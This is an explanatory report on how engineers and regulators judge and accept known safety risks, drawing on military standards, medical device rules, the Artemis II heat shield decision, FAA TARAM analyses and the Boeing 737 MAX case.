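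### When a fix deserves confidence

A team can sometimes trust a fix without knowing what caused the fault. The evidence is strongest when the team can turn the fault on and off. If the computer restarted in every rehearsal, stopped restarting after the team replaced the power supply, and began again when they put the old supply back, the old supply would almost certainly be responsible, even if nobody knew what was wrong inside it. Hecht treats a successful retest as proof that a repair has worked. That is reasonable for a fault that appeared every time, but not for one that appeared once.

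For an intermittent fault, engineers can replace every part that might have caused it, which Hecht calls a worst-case change-out. This works only if the list of suspect parts is complete and the new parts do not have the same defect. If the power supply has a design flaw, an identical replacement will have the same flaw. Replacing parts late in a project can also damage something else, so Hecht's checklist covers the risks of the rework.

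A third option is to make the fault harmless whatever its cause. The team could add a separate timer that keeps the engine firing while the computer restarts, then test it by forcing hundreds of restarts. These tests would provide good evidence of whether the timer works, but none about the original fault. Under JPL's rules the report would remain a Red Flag, because the effect rating doesn't take backups into account and the restart could recur. But the project manager would have a much better reason to accept the risk.

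A successful repair may protect only the unit that failed. Leitner describes an electronics board that shuts down because a capacitor has cracked. The capacitor had weak ceramic, and someone had touched it up by hand with a soldering iron. A new capacitor would fix that board, but every other board with parts from that manufacturer or similar handwork could have the same weakness. The team would discover this only by continuing to ask why the capacitor had cracked.

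### Why software faults resist probability estimates

Engineers can often estimate how often a valve will stick by observing many similar valves. This does not work well for software, because every copy contains the same fault. The fault appears whenever certain inputs, timing and internal state occur together, so the failure rate depends on how often users create those conditions. A new user or a new phase of a mission can change the rate even if the program stays the same.

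MIL-STD-882E, the US military's standard for system safety, rejects the usual approach, stating that the failure probability of a single software function "cannot be based on historical data" (quoted in Smith, 2018, *Verifying Software Control Categories (SCCs) Using Quantitative Fault Tree Analyses (FTAs)*). This is too strong for a product that millions of people use in the same way. BD's infusion records, for example, contained information about how often its pump's faults caused harm, although they would be a poor guide to a new version.

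The FDA warns that unrealistically low probability estimates can lead device makers to choose the wrong protective measures. When makers cannot estimate the probability adequately, it suggests identifying the failures that could create a hazardous situation and setting the probability of each software failure to 1, which means assuming that the failure occurs.

For the Alaris pump, engineers would assume that the low-battery alarm always stays silent, but not that a patient is harmed. They would then ask how often a pump runs its battery flat and how often a nurse would notice in time. Hospitals can help answer both questions, whereas nobody could have known before release how often the alarm would fail.

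Smith, a safety engineer at Booz Allen Hamilton, shows how protections outside the software affect the calculation, using fault trees, which are diagrams of the combinations of failures that lead to an accident. He assumes that the software always fails, an operator fails 1 time in 1,000, and a hardware protection fails 1 time in 10,000. If only an operator can prevent the accident, the probability of an accident is 1 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 1,000. If two independent hardware protections would both have to fail, it is 1 × 1/10,000 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 100 million.

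Smith's larger example shows how much a guess about software can distort the result. In a fictitious launching system whose software and firmware always fail, the probability of an accidental launch is about 1 in a million. When Smith assumes that each software failure has a probability of 0.1, the result falls to about 4 in a trillion, roughly 270,000 times lower. The drop is this large only because the tree multiplies the probabilities of several software failures as if they were independent. If one coding error could cause all of them, the lower figure would be badly wrong.

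Setting every probability to 1 removes a way to rank flaws. A flaw that appears at every start-up gets the same probability as one that requires a rare sequence of key presses. A company with 200 open flaws, as BD had, would still have to decide which to fix first. The US military's joint software safety handbook, which Smith also quotes, limits the rule to cases with no supporting analysis or assurance argument, so a team with good evidence for a lower probability can use that instead.

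### Rating how much the software controls

The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the original edition of MIL-STD-882E, rates hazards in general using a risk matrix that combines severity with probability. For software, it replaces probability with a rating of how much control the software has. The examples in the table are invented.

| Control category | What the software does | Example |
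|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment with no assured way for anyone or anything else to detect a problem and intervene | Fires a landing engine seconds before touchdown |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to act, or displays a warning that an operator must act on immediately | Heats a fuel tank that has a separate pressure-relief valve |
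| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with redundant independent protections for each hazardous condition | Requests a launch that a person must confirm, with two hardware locks |
| 4. Influential | Provides safety-related information, but no operator action is needed to avoid an accident | Shows long-term wear on a pump |
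| 5. No safety impact | Controls nothing hazardous and provides no safety information | Prints a visitor badge |

Software is semi-autonomous if an operator relies on its warning and must respond at once, because an accident can follow when the warning fails. Having a human operator therefore does not automatically put the software in a less serious category.

*MIL-STD-882E* (Smith, 2012) describes the process in four steps. Engineers start with an identified hazard, then choose the control category. They combine the category with the hazard's severity to get a software criticality index from 1 to 5, which determines how rigorous the work must be. Finally, they review whether the team has completed that work.

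At index 1, the team analyses the requirements, architecture, design and code, and does in-depth safety testing. Index 2 omits the code analysis, and index 3 omits the design analysis as well. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 means the software has no role in safety. Engineers use the results of the completed work to reassess the risk. If the team does not finish the required work, the hazard receives a risk level that depends on the index.

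Completing the work does not show how likely the software is to fail, because two programs could go through the same analyses and still contain very different faults. But an outsider can check whether an independent safety valve exists and whether anyone analysed the code, while a claimed failure rate of one in a billion may be impossible to check.

Designers can also lower the control category by adding a hardware protection or an operator check, which may reduce the analysis required. Smith notes that this could save money. It improves safety only if the protection is independent or the operator has enough time and information to act.

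The Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) is an amended edition of the standard, which may change again. In 2024, conference slides from the NDIA, a US defence industry association, described a working group that could recommend revising the standard, cancelling it or adopting a non-government one.

The method can still guide work on a fault that nobody can reproduce. Suppose software may have caused the Mars spacecraft's single restart. Radio signals take minutes to reach Mars, so controllers could not intervene during the engine firing, and the software would be autonomous unless the spacecraft carried an independent protection. That autonomy, combined with the possible loss of the spacecraft, would put the software at index 1. The team would have to analyse the code that runs during the firing, even if the computer never restarted again.

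## Deciding to release with problems open

After the danger of an open problem has been rated, someone still has to decide whether to use the system. In the US military, that person's rank depends on the size of the risk. Under the Department of Defense standard MIL-STD-882E, engineers look up each hazard in a risk matrix and take the result to an official with the authority to accept that level of risk.

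### The military risk matrix

The standard has four severity categories.

| Category | Harm to people | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injury or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | $1 million to just under $10 million |
| Marginal | Injury or illness costing at least one day of work | $100,000 to just under $1 million |
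| Negligible | Injury or illness costing no working days | Under $100,000 |

Environmental damage also counts, and meeting any one criterion is enough. A fault that could destroy a $10 million drone is therefore Catastrophic. The matrix combines these categories with the probability of a mishap over the life of one item.

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
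| Frequent: likely to occur often | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable: will occur several times | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional: likely to occur sometime | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote: unlikely but possible | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable: so unlikely that it may never occur | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A sixth level, Eliminated, is for hazards that no longer exist. Engineers cannot reach it by adding warnings, training or protective clothing.

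Under the acquisition rules Smith summarised in 2012, a programme manager could accept Low and Medium risks. Serious risks went to a program executive officer, who oversees several programmes, and High risks went to the component acquisition executive, the top buying official of a service such as the Army. A representative of the users must formally concur before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk. Karen Gill, Smith's colleague at Booz Allen Hamilton, described this concurrence as a recommendation, so the official may still refuse a risk that the users would accept.

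The 2012 text named one instruction as the source of these ranks. The Air Force's amended 2023 edition instead cites the "applicable" instructions in the department's 5000 series, so a programme has to check those before relying on the 2012 list. Local rules can also differ. The U.S. Air Force says that at Arnold Engineering Development Complex, one of its test centres, the commander approves High risks and tells higher safety offices within five working days of doing so. The centre also uses "Medium" for what the standard calls Serious.

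Formal acceptance will probably still be required even if the standard is replaced. Slides from NDIA (2023) describe a review of 31 possible replacements, and the review listed a formal acceptance requirement as essential.

### How an estimate changes who signs

Suppose a fuel line in an armoured vehicle could leak onto the exhaust and start a fire that kills the crew. The programme has drawn the line between Occasional and Remote at 1 in 1,000 over a vehicle's life, and engineers put the chance of a fatal fire at 1 in 800. The hazard is Catastrophic and Occasional, which makes the risk High, so the acquisition executive has to accept it. The engineers then fit a stronger clamp and lower their estimate by only 36%, to 1 in 1,250. The hazard is now Remote and the risk Serious, so the program executive officer can accept it instead.

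A less senior official could also sign if the engineers kept the old clamp and simply lowered their estimate of the chance of a fire. Testing could hardly prove them wrong, because showing with 95% confidence that the chance is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 vehicle lifetimes without a fire. The estimate therefore depends on the judgement of engineers who work for a programme manager responsible for cost and schedule. Without lying, they could choose the lower of two defensible estimates to avoid a meeting with a more senior official.

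Moving down one more row, to Improbable, would matter more because the risk would become Medium, and the programme manager could accept it without the users' formal concurrence. But Improbable generally means a probability of less than one in a million, so this would take either a very effective fix or a claim that would be hard to support.

The risk level can also depend on whether probability is assessed per vehicle or across the fleet. MIL-STD-882E describes each probability level twice, once for a single item and once for the whole inventory. At 1 in 1,250 per vehicle, a fleet of 5,000 would be expected to have four fatal fires. That fits the fleet description of Occasional ("will occur several times"), which makes the risk High again.

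The standard provides some protection against optimism, since programmes must record their numerical definitions of probability and representative data is generally preferable to judgement. But in this example Remote runs from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, and an official who sees only the word "Serious" cannot tell where in that range the hazard falls. It would help to show the official the estimate with its uncertainty, and to use the higher risk level whenever the uncertainty range crosses a boundary between levels.

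### Initial, event and target risk

The previous edition of the standard, from 2000, used "residual mishap risk" for the risk that remained after engineers had carried out or exhausted every mitigation. Smith explains that the term no longer fitted department policy, which from March 2007 required officials to accept a risk before exposing anyone to a known hazard. The old concept required acceptance at only one point. It had also encouraged programmes to "close" hazards and stop looking for ways to reduce them.

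The 2012 edition replaced it with three terms. Initial risk is the first assessment, kept on file as a baseline. Target risk is the level the programme manager plans to reach. Event risk, the one officials accept, is the risk of a particular configuration during a particular event, such as a test or the delivery of the first vehicles to a unit.

For the armoured vehicle, the initial risk is High and the target is Serious. If the Army wants the first 50 vehicles before the new clamps arrive, their event risk is still High, so the acquisition executive has to sign to accept it. The clamps do not lower the event risk until they are on the vehicles and engineers have verified that they work.

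New evidence can also raise the estimated risk after delivery, and someone must then accept the higher level before use continues. The alternative is to ground the fleet, which Smith's colleague Gill says military users generally find unacceptable. She recommends warning and training operators immediately and setting a deadline to fund and install the fix. Without a deadline, a warning can remain the main protection for years, as it did with the Alaris pump.

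### Weighing risk against benefit in medical devices

Medical device makers generally follow ISO 14971, an international standard for risk management last revised in 2019. Before evaluating any risks, a maker writes down its criteria for accepting individual risks and how it will judge them together. This makes it harder to change the criteria later so that a particular fault passes. But the maker chooses its own criteria, and a regulator may disagree, as the FDA did with BD's assessment of its pump.

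A risk that fails the criteria does not necessarily prevent a device's release. If the maker cannot practicably reduce the risk further, it may examine whether the device's medical benefits outweigh it. Those benefits depend on what other treatments patients have. An implanted heart pump that caused a stroke in 1 patient in 50 could be worth accepting for patients who would otherwise die within weeks, but not for patients whom a safer drug would treat equally well.

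The military matrix does not account for benefit. An ambulance and a parade vehicle with the same fire hazard get the same risk level, although a commander has a much better reason to use the ambulance. The official who signs can consider this, but the risk level will not reflect it.

### Why acceptable risks may not be acceptable together

ISO 14971 also requires the manufacturer to judge a device's overall residual risk after dealing with the individual risks. A device can fail this step even if every risk in its register was judged acceptable on its own.

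One reason is that small chances add up, as they did for the ten Red Flag problems. Suppose the armoured vehicle has 40 independent Catastrophic hazards, each with a 1 in 2,000 chance of killing someone during the vehicle's life. Each is Remote and therefore Serious. Together, their chance of killing someone is about 1 in 50. A single hazard with that chance would be rated High, yet the acquisition executive would not have to sign for any of the 40. A team could even lower a rating from High to Serious by splitting an entry. If a fuel fire has a chance of 1 in 800, the team could record the left and right fuel lines as separate hazards, each with a chance of 1 in 1,600.

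Adding up the probabilities can still understate the danger, because the protective measures for different faults may depend on the same person. Five pump faults might each be acceptable if a nurse responds within a minute. If a power cut sets off all five alarms in different rooms, the nurse cannot reach them all in time.

A measure that reduces one risk can increase another. NASA accepted such a trade on Artemis II, which carried four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026. The agency changed the capsule's path home to protect the heat shield, which reduced the capsule's ability to steer away from bad weather at the landing site.

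### The damage on Artemis I

The heat shield of NASA's Orion capsule is made of 186 blocks of Avcoat, a material that should char and wear away evenly during re-entry. On the uncrewed Artemis I flight in 2022, it cracked and shed pieces of char in more than 100 places. The space reporter Berger (2026) noted in *Is Orion's heat shield really safe?* that the structure underneath reached 160°F, against a limit of 500°F. A crew would therefore have been safe, but engineers had not predicted the damage and could not yet tell how much worse it might be next time.

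The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024) describes other open problems: unexpected melting in the bolts that join Orion's two modules, and 24 anomalies in the spacecraft's power distribution.

In December 2024 NASA announced the cause of the char loss. Artemis I had dipped into the atmosphere, skipped back out and then made its final descent. Between the dip and the descent, the outside of the shield heated more slowly while hot material inside kept producing gas. Most of the Avcoat was not permeable enough to let the gas escape, so pressure built up until the material cracked. This did not happen in ground tests before the flight because they used much higher heating rates, at which a permeable layer of char forms and releases the gas.

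The evidence for this explanation was good. Engineers reproduced the cracking in a test chamber, and the few permeable areas of the Artemis I shield had not cracked. An independent review team agreed with the explanation, although NASA blacked out much of the report it released.

The same finding meant that the next flight, which carried astronauts, had a worse heat shield than Artemis I in one crucial respect. About 6% of the Artemis I shield was permeable, but none of the Artemis II shield was, according to the CNN reporter Wattles in *The Artemis II astronauts are heading home*. NASA had made that change before Artemis I flew, when nobody knew that permeability would matter.

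### The decision to fly

The shield was already attached to the capsule, and fitting a redesigned one would have delayed the flight by at least a year and a half, according to CBS News' *As Artemis II heads back to Earth, crew stakes their lives*. Berger reports that managers also considered keeping the crew in low Earth orbit, flying another uncrewed mission around the Moon, and using the capsule or heat shield intended for Artemis III.

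NASA chose to keep the heat shield and change the reentry path. Artemis II would make a shorter skip and descend more steeply, cutting the time under heat from 14 minutes to 8. The shield would get somewhat hotter for a couple of those minutes, but the extra heat would help keep the char permeable.

Engineers also tested what would happen if large pieces of Avcoat came off completely, by exposing the structure underneath to intense heat for between 10 seconds and 10 minutes. They concluded that the capsule would hold together, protect the crew and float. These tests are probably the strongest part of NASA's case, because they do not depend on predicting the cracks correctly. However, nobody had designed that structure as a backup. Steve Scotti, a NASA researcher who advised the investigation, told Wattles it was lucky that the structure was there.

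Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat shield specialist, thought the decision was wrong. His main technical objection was that NASA's computer model of cracking could estimate when a crack would start but not how it would grow, and pieces of the shield break off when cracks grow. Danny Olivas, another former astronaut, accepted this limitation. He was reassured because the model's predictions matched laboratory tests and the conditions that had caused the cracking on Artemis I.

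Olivas told Berger in late 2025 that he would be reluctant to fly on Orion. He changed his mind after a three-hour meeting in January 2026, at which NASA's new administrator, Jared Isaacman, let him and Camarda question the engineers. Berger, who was in the room, described Camarda as less combative by the end, but Zimmerman reports in *Former astronaut once again blasts NASA decision to fly Artemis-2 manned* that Camarda later said the meeting had not eased his concerns. Because Isaacman had announced at the start that he accepted the plan, the meeting was better suited to explaining the decision than to testing it.

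Participants in the formal pre-launch review in March had a chance to object and nobody did, Wattles reports in *Unanimous vote in key risk assessment*. The best-known critics no longer worked at NASA, so the unanimity is less impressive than it sounds. The astronauts' agreement may count for more. They attended remotely, and according to Berger they had begun as doubters, especially the commander, Reid Wiseman. Their position resembled that of a military user representative, except that they would be on board themselves.

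### The missing loss-of-crew figure

NASA estimated a 1 in 125 chance of losing the Orion capsule on Artemis I, but refused to publish an estimate for Artemis II. John Honeycutt, who chaired the mission management team, told reporters he was not sure what such numbers "mean in reality", since the rocket had flown only once.

A precise risk estimate based on little data can create false confidence. According to Camarda, NASA estimated in the early 1980s that the chance of a deadly malfunction on the space shuttle was about 1 in 100,000. The shuttle programme lost two crews in 135 flights, or 1 in 67.5.

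But even a wide range from NASA would have been more informative than no figure. In Scientific American's *NASA's Artemis II moon mission engulfed by debate*, Ed Pope, a heat shield engineer outside NASA, put the chance of heat shield failure between 1 in 5 and 1 in 50. This was his personal judgement, and 1 in 5 looks hard to reconcile with the tests on the underlying structure. Still, readers could see how far he was from NASA's "full confidence" and ask for the reasons. Without a figure from NASA, they could not compare the extra risk with an 18-month delay or add it to the mission's other risks.

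Verbal descriptions of risk are a poor substitute for numerical estimates. Scotti, who supported the flight, called the risk "moderate". On the military risk matrix, a hazard that could kill the crew is Medium only if its probability is Improbable, which generally means below 1 in a million. Even Pope's most optimistic estimate was 20,000 times that threshold.

### What the landing showed

The crew landed safely on 10 April 2026. Fortune (2026) described the re-entry plan under the heading "It paid off", but a safe landing was likely on almost anyone's estimate. The crew had an 80% chance of landing safely if the risk of failure was 1 in 5, and a 99.9% chance if it was 1 in 1,000. Someone who had considered these two estimates of the risk equally plausible should now favour the lower one by only about 5 to 4. Camarda himself had expected the crew to return, and feared that NASA would take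 a safe flight as proof that its decision-making was sound.

The condition of the shield is much better evidence. Before the landing, NASA expected some char loss but less than on Artemis I, according to National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test*. In October, NASA (2026) reported nine spots of char loss, compared with 103 on Artemis I. A shield with no permeable areas did far better on the new path, which strongly supports NASA's explanation of the char loss and its choice of remedy. But the capsule entered the atmosphere within 192 feet of its target, so the flight provided little evidence of how the shield would perform in an off-course re-entry. Engineers were still taking samples from the shield when NASA published these results.

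The decision has to be judged on what managers knew before launch. They had reproduced the fault, chosen a remedy that addressed its cause, and tested what would happen if the remedy failed. This work made a fairly strong case that the crew would survive. The case for putting a crew on this flight was weaker, because an uncrewed flight could have tested the new path without endangering anyone. Amit Kshatriya, NASA's associate administrator, told Berger that swapping in the Artemis III capsule would have required too many modifications, and that the agency was trying to move quickly. Speed can be a legitimate benefit, but NASA did not publish the risk estimate that outsiders would need to judge whether moving quickly was worth the danger.

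Artemis III, planned for 2027, will have a heat shield made of more permeable Avcoat. The change should reduce cracking, but it limits how much the Artemis II results can support the decision to fly Artemis III. Because event risk applies to a specific configuration, managers will have to accept the new shield's risk separately.

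## Tracking known hazards in service

A risk acceptance reflects what engineers knew on the day an official signed it. Once the system is in use, some faults turn out to be more common than expected, and the system and its users change. The last of the eight elements of MIL-STD-882E requires the programme office to maintain its hazard tracking system for the rest of the system's life.

### From a field report to a new signature

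According to the text of the standard reproduced on AcqNotes, a reference site on US defence acquisition, the programme office must watch for changes in interfaces, users, hardware, software and missions, and for new data on mishaps and the system's condition. Several of these changes can raise a risk before anything breaks. For example, vehicle parts that never gave trouble in Germany may overheat when an army starts using the vehicle in the desert. Safety staff may not hear about such a change unless they take part in the process that approves it, so the standard requires procedures to keep them informed.

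The armoured vehicle whose fuel line could leak onto the exhaust illustrates the procedure. Its engineers put the chance of a fatal fire at 1 in 1,250 over a vehicle's life, which made the risk Serious. Suppose they had combined a 1 in 100 chance of a fuel fire with an 8% chance that such a fire kills someone. The army has 1,000 of these vehicles, each expected to last 20 years, so after two years the fleet has used the equivalent of 100 vehicle lifetimes.

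The office first collects reports. Two crews have put out engine fires, a mechanic has found a scorched exhaust cover, and a depot has replaced a burnt hose. Somebody then has to match all four reports to the fuel-line entry in the register. If clerks open four new entries instead, each incident looks isolated and the fuel-line hazard keeps its old rating.

Once the reports are matched, engineers can revise the rating. They had expected one fire in 100 lifetimes but observed four. If their estimate were right, four or more fires would occur only about 2% of the time. They therefore raise the estimated chance of a fire to 4 in 100. The chance of a fatal fire becomes 0.04 × 0.08, or about 1 in 310. The hazard moves from Remote to Occasional, and the risk from Serious to High.

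The office next chooses interim measures, such as inspecting the hose before every trip, and sets a deadline for replacing it, because the standard's life-cycle element does not contain one. Engineers can estimate the risk of delaying replacement. The fleet accumulates 50 lifetimes of use a year, so each year with the old hose carries roughly a 15% chance of at least one fatal fire, unless the inspections reduce it.

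Finally, because the revised risk is now High, the decision to accept it moves up to the acquisition executive, and the users' representative must concur again. According to AcqNotes, one system may need several such acceptances during its life, and the office must record each one in the tracking system. If field data show that a risk is lower than engineers thought, the office has to go through the same acceptance process.

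### Deferring a repair until a fixed date

Airlines follow a much faster version of this procedure when a part breaks on one aircraft. With some exceptions, a general US flight rule quoted by Code7700, a reference site for pilots, prohibits takeoff with inoperative instruments or equipment unless the aircraft has an approved minimum equipment list and a letter authorising the list's use.

The manufacturer develops a master list for each aircraft type, and the regulator approves it. Each airline then writes its own list, which can be stricter than the master list but not more lenient. Airlines may dispatch aircraft only under their own list, according to Pilot John, a supplier of aircraft ground equipment.

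An item belongs on the list only if someone has assessed whether the aircraft can fly safely without it. If an airline wants to add equipment that nobody assessed when the FAA approved the design, the FAA (2022) calls it an "unevaluated relief item". The list can also set conditions for flying without an item. In a hypothetical example, an aircraft may fly with one of its two air-conditioning units broken if it stays below 25,000 feet and technicians check the other unit before each flight.

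Each item has a repair category that limits how long the airline can wait. Longer limits mean more flights with the item broken, and the FAA gives a formula for this in its draft *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook*. In simplified form:

*F*<sub>eff</sub> ≈ *F* × (1 + *P* × *T*/2)

Here, *F* is the chance that the item fails on a given flight, *P* is the chance that the airline defers the repair, and *T* is the number of flights the aircraft could make before the limit. The formula assumes that a deferred repair takes half the permitted time on average. The last column of the table shows the result for an item that fails once in 10,000 flights, on aircraft that make five flights a day, at an airline that defers 80% of repairs.

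| Category | Time allowed | Flights with the item broken, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Stated separately for each item | Depends on the item |
| B | 3 days | 7 |
| C | 10 days | 21 |
| D | 120 days | 241 |

Moving the item from category B to category D would therefore increase exposure about 34-fold, even though the part would be no less reliable. It would also increase the chance that an independent fault in a backup occurs on the same flight.

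The rules also define when the time limits start. For category B, the three days exclude the day of discovery, according to Bentley (2017), so an airline that finds a fault on Monday has until the end of Thursday to fix it. A category A limit set in flights or flight hours starts with the next flight.

An expiry date ends permission to operate with a known hazard unless someone acts, whereas open-ended acceptance lets use continue until someone chooses to stop it. For example, an aircraft with a category C fault loses its permission to fly with that fault if the repair is unfinished after ten days, so someone at the airline has to deal with it. If BD's advice to keep Alaris pumps plugged in had expired after a year, the company would have had to justify an extension while it was receiving reports of injuries.

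An expiry date may require an airline to ground a safe aircraft because a cheap part has not arrived, and a hospital with no spare pumps cannot stop treating patients when the date passes. Even then, the date can force someone to review the risk and sign for an extension.

The minimum equipment list works because the airline can replace a broken part with a good one. That does not help with a design flaw, which affects every aircraft of the type.

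### Estimating the risk to a fleet

The FAA uses its Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) to estimate the danger of leaving a fault uncorrected on large aircraft. Before introducing TARAM in 2011, the agency relied mainly on engineering judgement, according to its draft policy statement, *Risk Assessment Methodology for Transport Category Airplanes*. The FAA released the statement for comment along with a draft handbook, according to MARPA's *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment* (2025). The formulas and limits below come from that handbook.

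For a fault that occurs at a constant rate, engineers multiply seven inputs:

Fleet risk = *F* × *U* × *T* × *Σ* × *CP* × *FIR* × *EO*

- *F*: how often the fault occurs per flight hour
- *U*: how many hours each aircraft flies per day
- *T*: the number of days covered
- *Σ*: the average number of affected aircraft
- *CP*: the chance that the fault leads to a particular accident
- *FIR*: the share of people on board who die in such an accident, based on past cases
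- *EO*: the number of people exposed.

The result is the number of deaths to expect if nobody corrects the fault. Engineers also calculate the risk to one person per flight hour, which is *F* × *CP* × *FIR*. They need both figures because a dangerous fault on only five aircraft may lead to few expected deaths yet put every passenger on those aircraft at unacceptable risk.

A fault's frequency can be difficult to determine. If the fault has never occurred, engineers can estimate its rate as 0.693 divided by the hours flown, which would give a 50% chance of seeing no occurrences so far. A design error present in every aircraft from the start has no failure rate of its own, so engineers use the frequency of whatever triggers it.

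In a fictional FAA example, an entertainment control unit has a capacitor that can short-circuit and start a fire. Nine short circuits occurred in 8.64 million flight hours, or about one per million hours. The fleet will average 335 aircraft over the next 33 years, with each flying 2.1 hours a day, so engineers expect 8.8 more short circuits.

To complete the calculation, suppose that 1 short circuit in 50 causes a crash that kills all 160 people on board. The fleet risk is then 8.8 × 1/50 × 160, or about 28 deaths. The risk to one person is about 2 in 100 million per flight hour. Engineers compare these results with the FAA's guidelines:

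| Measure | Guideline | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet risk with no required fix | 3 deaths | Helps decide whether the fault is a safety issue |
| Risk per flight hour with no required fix | 1 in 10 million | Helps decide whether the fault is a safety issue |
| Fleet risk until aircraft are fixed | 3 deaths, or 1 when the aim is to prevent a second catastrophic airline accident | Limits the time for the fix |
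| Risk per flight hour until aircraft are fixed | 1 in 1 million | Consider urgent action |
| Risk per flight hour until aircraft are fixed | 1 in 100,000 | Aircraft should not carry commercial passengers for any period |

The capacitor's risk exceeds the fleet guideline but not the hourly one, so each flight is fairly safe but the fleet will probably need a fix. In the FAA's example, aircraft receive the new part after an average of two years. About 562 aircraft are flying during that time, which gives 2.9 expected deaths, just under the limit of 3. If the fault had already destroyed an airliner, the limit would be 1, and aircraft would have to receive the part within an average of about 250 days.

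Where fewer than 150 people are exposed, the FAA bases its limit on the share of occupants killed, not the number. Otherwise, a fault in a small aircraft could seem minor just because each crash would kill few people.

None of these figures automatically grounds an aircraft. A Corrective Action Review Board considers them with other evidence, and only the FAA's administrator can order a grounding, according to the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022).

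The FAA tells its engineers to use their best estimate for each input and not to inflate uncertain figures, since an exaggerated risk could divert staff from a worse problem. It recommends repeating the calculation with high and low values for uncertain inputs, varying one or two at a time. The National Academies found this inadequate because the FAA's decision guidance considered only single-figure estimates of risk, without fully accounting for how several uncertain inputs could combine. They also learned that the agency had only one recognised expert in the method.

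### The Boeing 737 MAX after the first crash

In October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed after a faulty sensor wrongly indicated that the aircraft was meeting the oncoming air at too steep an angle. The false reading activated the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that responds to a steep angle by pushing the nose down. The FAA issued an emergency directive on 7 November reminding pilots how to handle the problem, and completed a TARAM analysis on 3 December, according to FlightGlobal.

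According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, the FAA assumed that 4,800 aircraft would fly over a 30-year fleet life, and that 1 pilot in 100 would fail to react properly when MCAS activated by mistake. It also assumed that a crash would kill everyone on board, plus 5 people on the ground for every 100 in the aircraft. With the directive in force but no software fix, the FAA predicted more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths. The guideline in the current draft handbook is 3.

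The FAA let the aircraft keep flying because it expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019 and thought the directive gave enough protection until then. A rough calculation shows why this could look reasonable. If each of the 4,800 aircraft flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would mean one per 9,600 aircraft-years. Assuming each aircraft flew 3,000 hours a year, the risk would be about 1 in 29 million per flight hour, well below the level at which the draft handbook suggests urgent action.

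The expected deaths before the fix looked worse. With the 387 aircraft in service by March 2019, the chance of a crash over eight months would have been about 2.7%, or roughly 5 expected deaths. That exceeds the draft handbook's limit of 3 and is about five times its limit for preventing a second accident. The FAA's own calculation for this period may have differed, but a long wait was hard to justify even with optimistic assumptions about pilots.

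Those assumptions mattered because the predicted number of crashes is proportional to the share of pilots assumed to fail. If that share had been half instead of 1 in 100, every result would have been 50 times higher. The hourly risk would have passed the level for urgent action, and engineers would have expected at least one crash before July.

AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reported that the FAA expected 99 of 100 crews to follow the directive and react within 10 seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken longer than 10 seconds and called the result "catastrophic". The House Transportation Committee found that Boeing had mentioned the test in at least six internal documents, but found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about it. One slow response is not enough to establish a failure rate, but it should have prompted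 more tests before anyone assumed that 99% of crews would succeed.

Boeing assumed that an MCAS failure would be a familiar problem with a familiar remedy. During certification, it also judged repeated activations to be no worse than a single one. But a bad sensor could set off several other warnings, and the pilots had to work out which problem to deal with first. The US National Transportation Safety Board later concluded in *NTSB Safety Recommendations Report Arising from the Boeing 737 MAX-8 Fatal Accidents* that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts would affect pilots' responses.

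Boeing had postponed repairing the alert for disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors, and it did not work on the Lion Air aircraft. Indonesian investigators found that its absence left the crew less aware of what was wrong. Boeing and the FAA did not consider the alert critical to safety, but it should have been reassessed once pilots became the main protection against MCAS, because it could help them diagnose a bad sensor.

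The FAA asks engineers to check a TARAM estimate against past events. The Lion Air crash in October 2018 suggested that the estimate for the 737 MAX was too low, because at the predicted rate the fleet had at most about a 3.5% chance of a crash by then. The FAA could reasonably have replied that the Lion Air pilots had not received its directive, but that explanation became much weaker on 10 March 2019, when an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed four months after the directive. The predicted chance of a crash in those months was less than 1 in 70. The two accidents killed 346 people, and the aircraft was grounded only after the second.

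Boeing delivered nearly 150 of the aircraft between the crashes. Pausing deliveries would have limited exposure without grounding any aircraft already in service. The directive instead relied entirely on pilots to control the risk.

At a hearing in December 2019, FAA Administrator Steve Dickson defended the decision by saying the agency had not known the root cause of the Lion Air crash. But he later told the committee in writing that the FAA had already decided on a design change when it issued the directive. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's top safety official, acknowledged that the directive was an interim measure and said the agency relied on pilots as "part of the system". He also said he was unfamiliar with the details of the TARAM analysis.

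The committee could not establish which senior leaders knew about the predicted crashes, because the FAA did not answer that question. Under the military procedure, the higher estimate would have required a new acceptance from an official with the right authority. That official would have had to review the prediction and take responsibility for it, although this would not have corrected the assumption about pilots.

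### A nuclear hazard that stayed open for decades

Some hazards stay open much longer than the 737 MAX flaw did because engineers keep finding new aspects of the problem. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a programme for generic issues, which are safety concerns that affect many plants. One of them, GSI-191, concerned pressurised water reactors, a common reactor type.

If a large pipe breaks in such a reactor, water collects in a sump at the bottom of the containment building. Pumps send it back through strainers to cool the core. The escaping water can tear insulation and paint loose, and this debris can clog the strainers. The NRC warned in 2012 that clogging would stop the cooling and could lead to core damage and containment failure.

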